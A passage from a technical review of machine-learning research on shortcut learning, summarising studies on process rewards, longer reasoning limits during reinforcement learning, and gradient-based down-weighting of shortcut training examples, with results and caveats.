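|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
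| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Process rewards raised accuracy by less than two points on the original problems but by 15 to 30 points on the altered ones. Models trained on outcomes often restated the new rule correctly and then calculated in the usual order. Chen and colleagues also trained probes to identify which operation a symbol stood for in problems where, for instance, "+" meant multiplication. Probe accuracy stayed near chance at every layer of the outcome-trained models but improved in the deeper layers of the process-trained ones.

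These are large differences, although the probe results come from a single run per model. The paper gives few details of how the researchers trained the two versions, so the gain may partly come from more feedback. The models are also small, and Chen and colleagues have not tested whether the effect holds in the largest models.

### Longer reasoning during training

Xue and colleagues studied whether allowing more reasoning can help even when the reward depends only on the final answer. More reasoning can change which rules a model is likely to learn, although it adds no information about the intended method.

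On the three-hour clock, for example, suppose the model must produce its answer by applying one fixed step four times. The correct rule is possible, because four moves around the clock have the same result as one. The rule that sends 2 to 1 is impossible because it swaps 1 and 2, which four applications of a single step cannot do. If the step swaps them, four applications put them back, and if it leaves them alone, they are never swapped. The rule that sends 2 to itself is also impossible. Under that rule, 0 goes to 1, and a second application takes it to 2, where it stays. But with only three numbers, any step that eventually takes 0 to 2 and keeps it there does so within two applications, so four applications would take 0 to 2 instead of 1. Only the correct rule remains, even though the model was never given the answer for 2.

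More repetition is not always better. Applying the rule three times makes the correct rule impossible, and applying it five times makes the wrong rule that swaps 1 and 2 possible again. Xue and colleagues proved that most large numbers of repetitions work for suitable clock sizes, including at least 75% of them on a clock with 2,311 hours.

Another theorem covers a simplified transformer that uses an even number of repeated updates to estimate the coefficients of a linear equation from examples in its input. If the inputs have a variance of 1 or 3 in training and 2.5 in the test, the training loss is zero for any even number of updates, but the test loss per coefficient falls from 0.063 with two updates to 0.004 with four. In both theorems, results improve outside the training distribution without improving within it.

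The experiments showed the same pattern. In one, a transformer that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly had to make four jumps back through a sequence of symbols, each determined by where the current symbol had last appeared. Its accuracy on sequences from the training distribution was nearly 100% after about two passes, while its accuracy on a different class of sequences kept improving up to about 44 passes.

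In the other experiment, Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve polynomial equations, each with a different limit on its reasoning, from 128 to 4,096 tokens. They also tested the models on arithmetic expressions. Accuracy on equations peaked with a limit of 256, but accuracy on arithmetic kept rising with higher limits. The same trend appeared when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test, so the limit during testing doesn't explain it. With training limits of 128 and 256, rewards began to rise just as the models' answers suddenly became shorter, and the models eventually learned to answer with little intermediate reasoning.

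These results suggest that a tight limit can push a model towards a less general method. They don't show that the model learned better arithmetic with a higher limit, because training with a tight limit may instead have weakened step-by-step skills it already had. Xue and colleagues also note that longer reasoning may not help if a shortcut remains available and training does not penalise it enough.

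### Down-weighting shortcut examples

Training could also give less weight to examples that encourage shortcuts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, identify such examples by their gradients, the directions in which they would change the model's weights. For each example they calculate two numbers. A is the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the average gradient on a validation set, so it is high if learning from the example would also help on that set. R is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning. The shortcut score and the example's weight are

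S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6 and a weight of about 0.17, while one with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 keeps its full weight of 1. In a further step, the method removes parts of the gradient that it treats as harmful.

Cao and colleagues tested a transformer with only 3.2 million parameters on three artificial tasks. In one, it had to say whether the sum of two numbers was at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. On test items where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, accuracy averaged across the three tasks was 19.4% after ordinary training, 36.0% with Group DRO and 87.9% with the new method. The 87.9% may depend heavily on the run, because their separate search over settings gave 74.2% with the same ones.

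The validation set is essential to this result. In training, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% the intended one, so where the two rules disagree, the training labels would mostly match the shortcut. All 500 validation examples followed the intended rule, and the method uses them to determine which rule to prefer. None of the eleven methods in the comparison simply trained the model on those 500 examples, so we can't tell how much the gradient calculations add beyond that.
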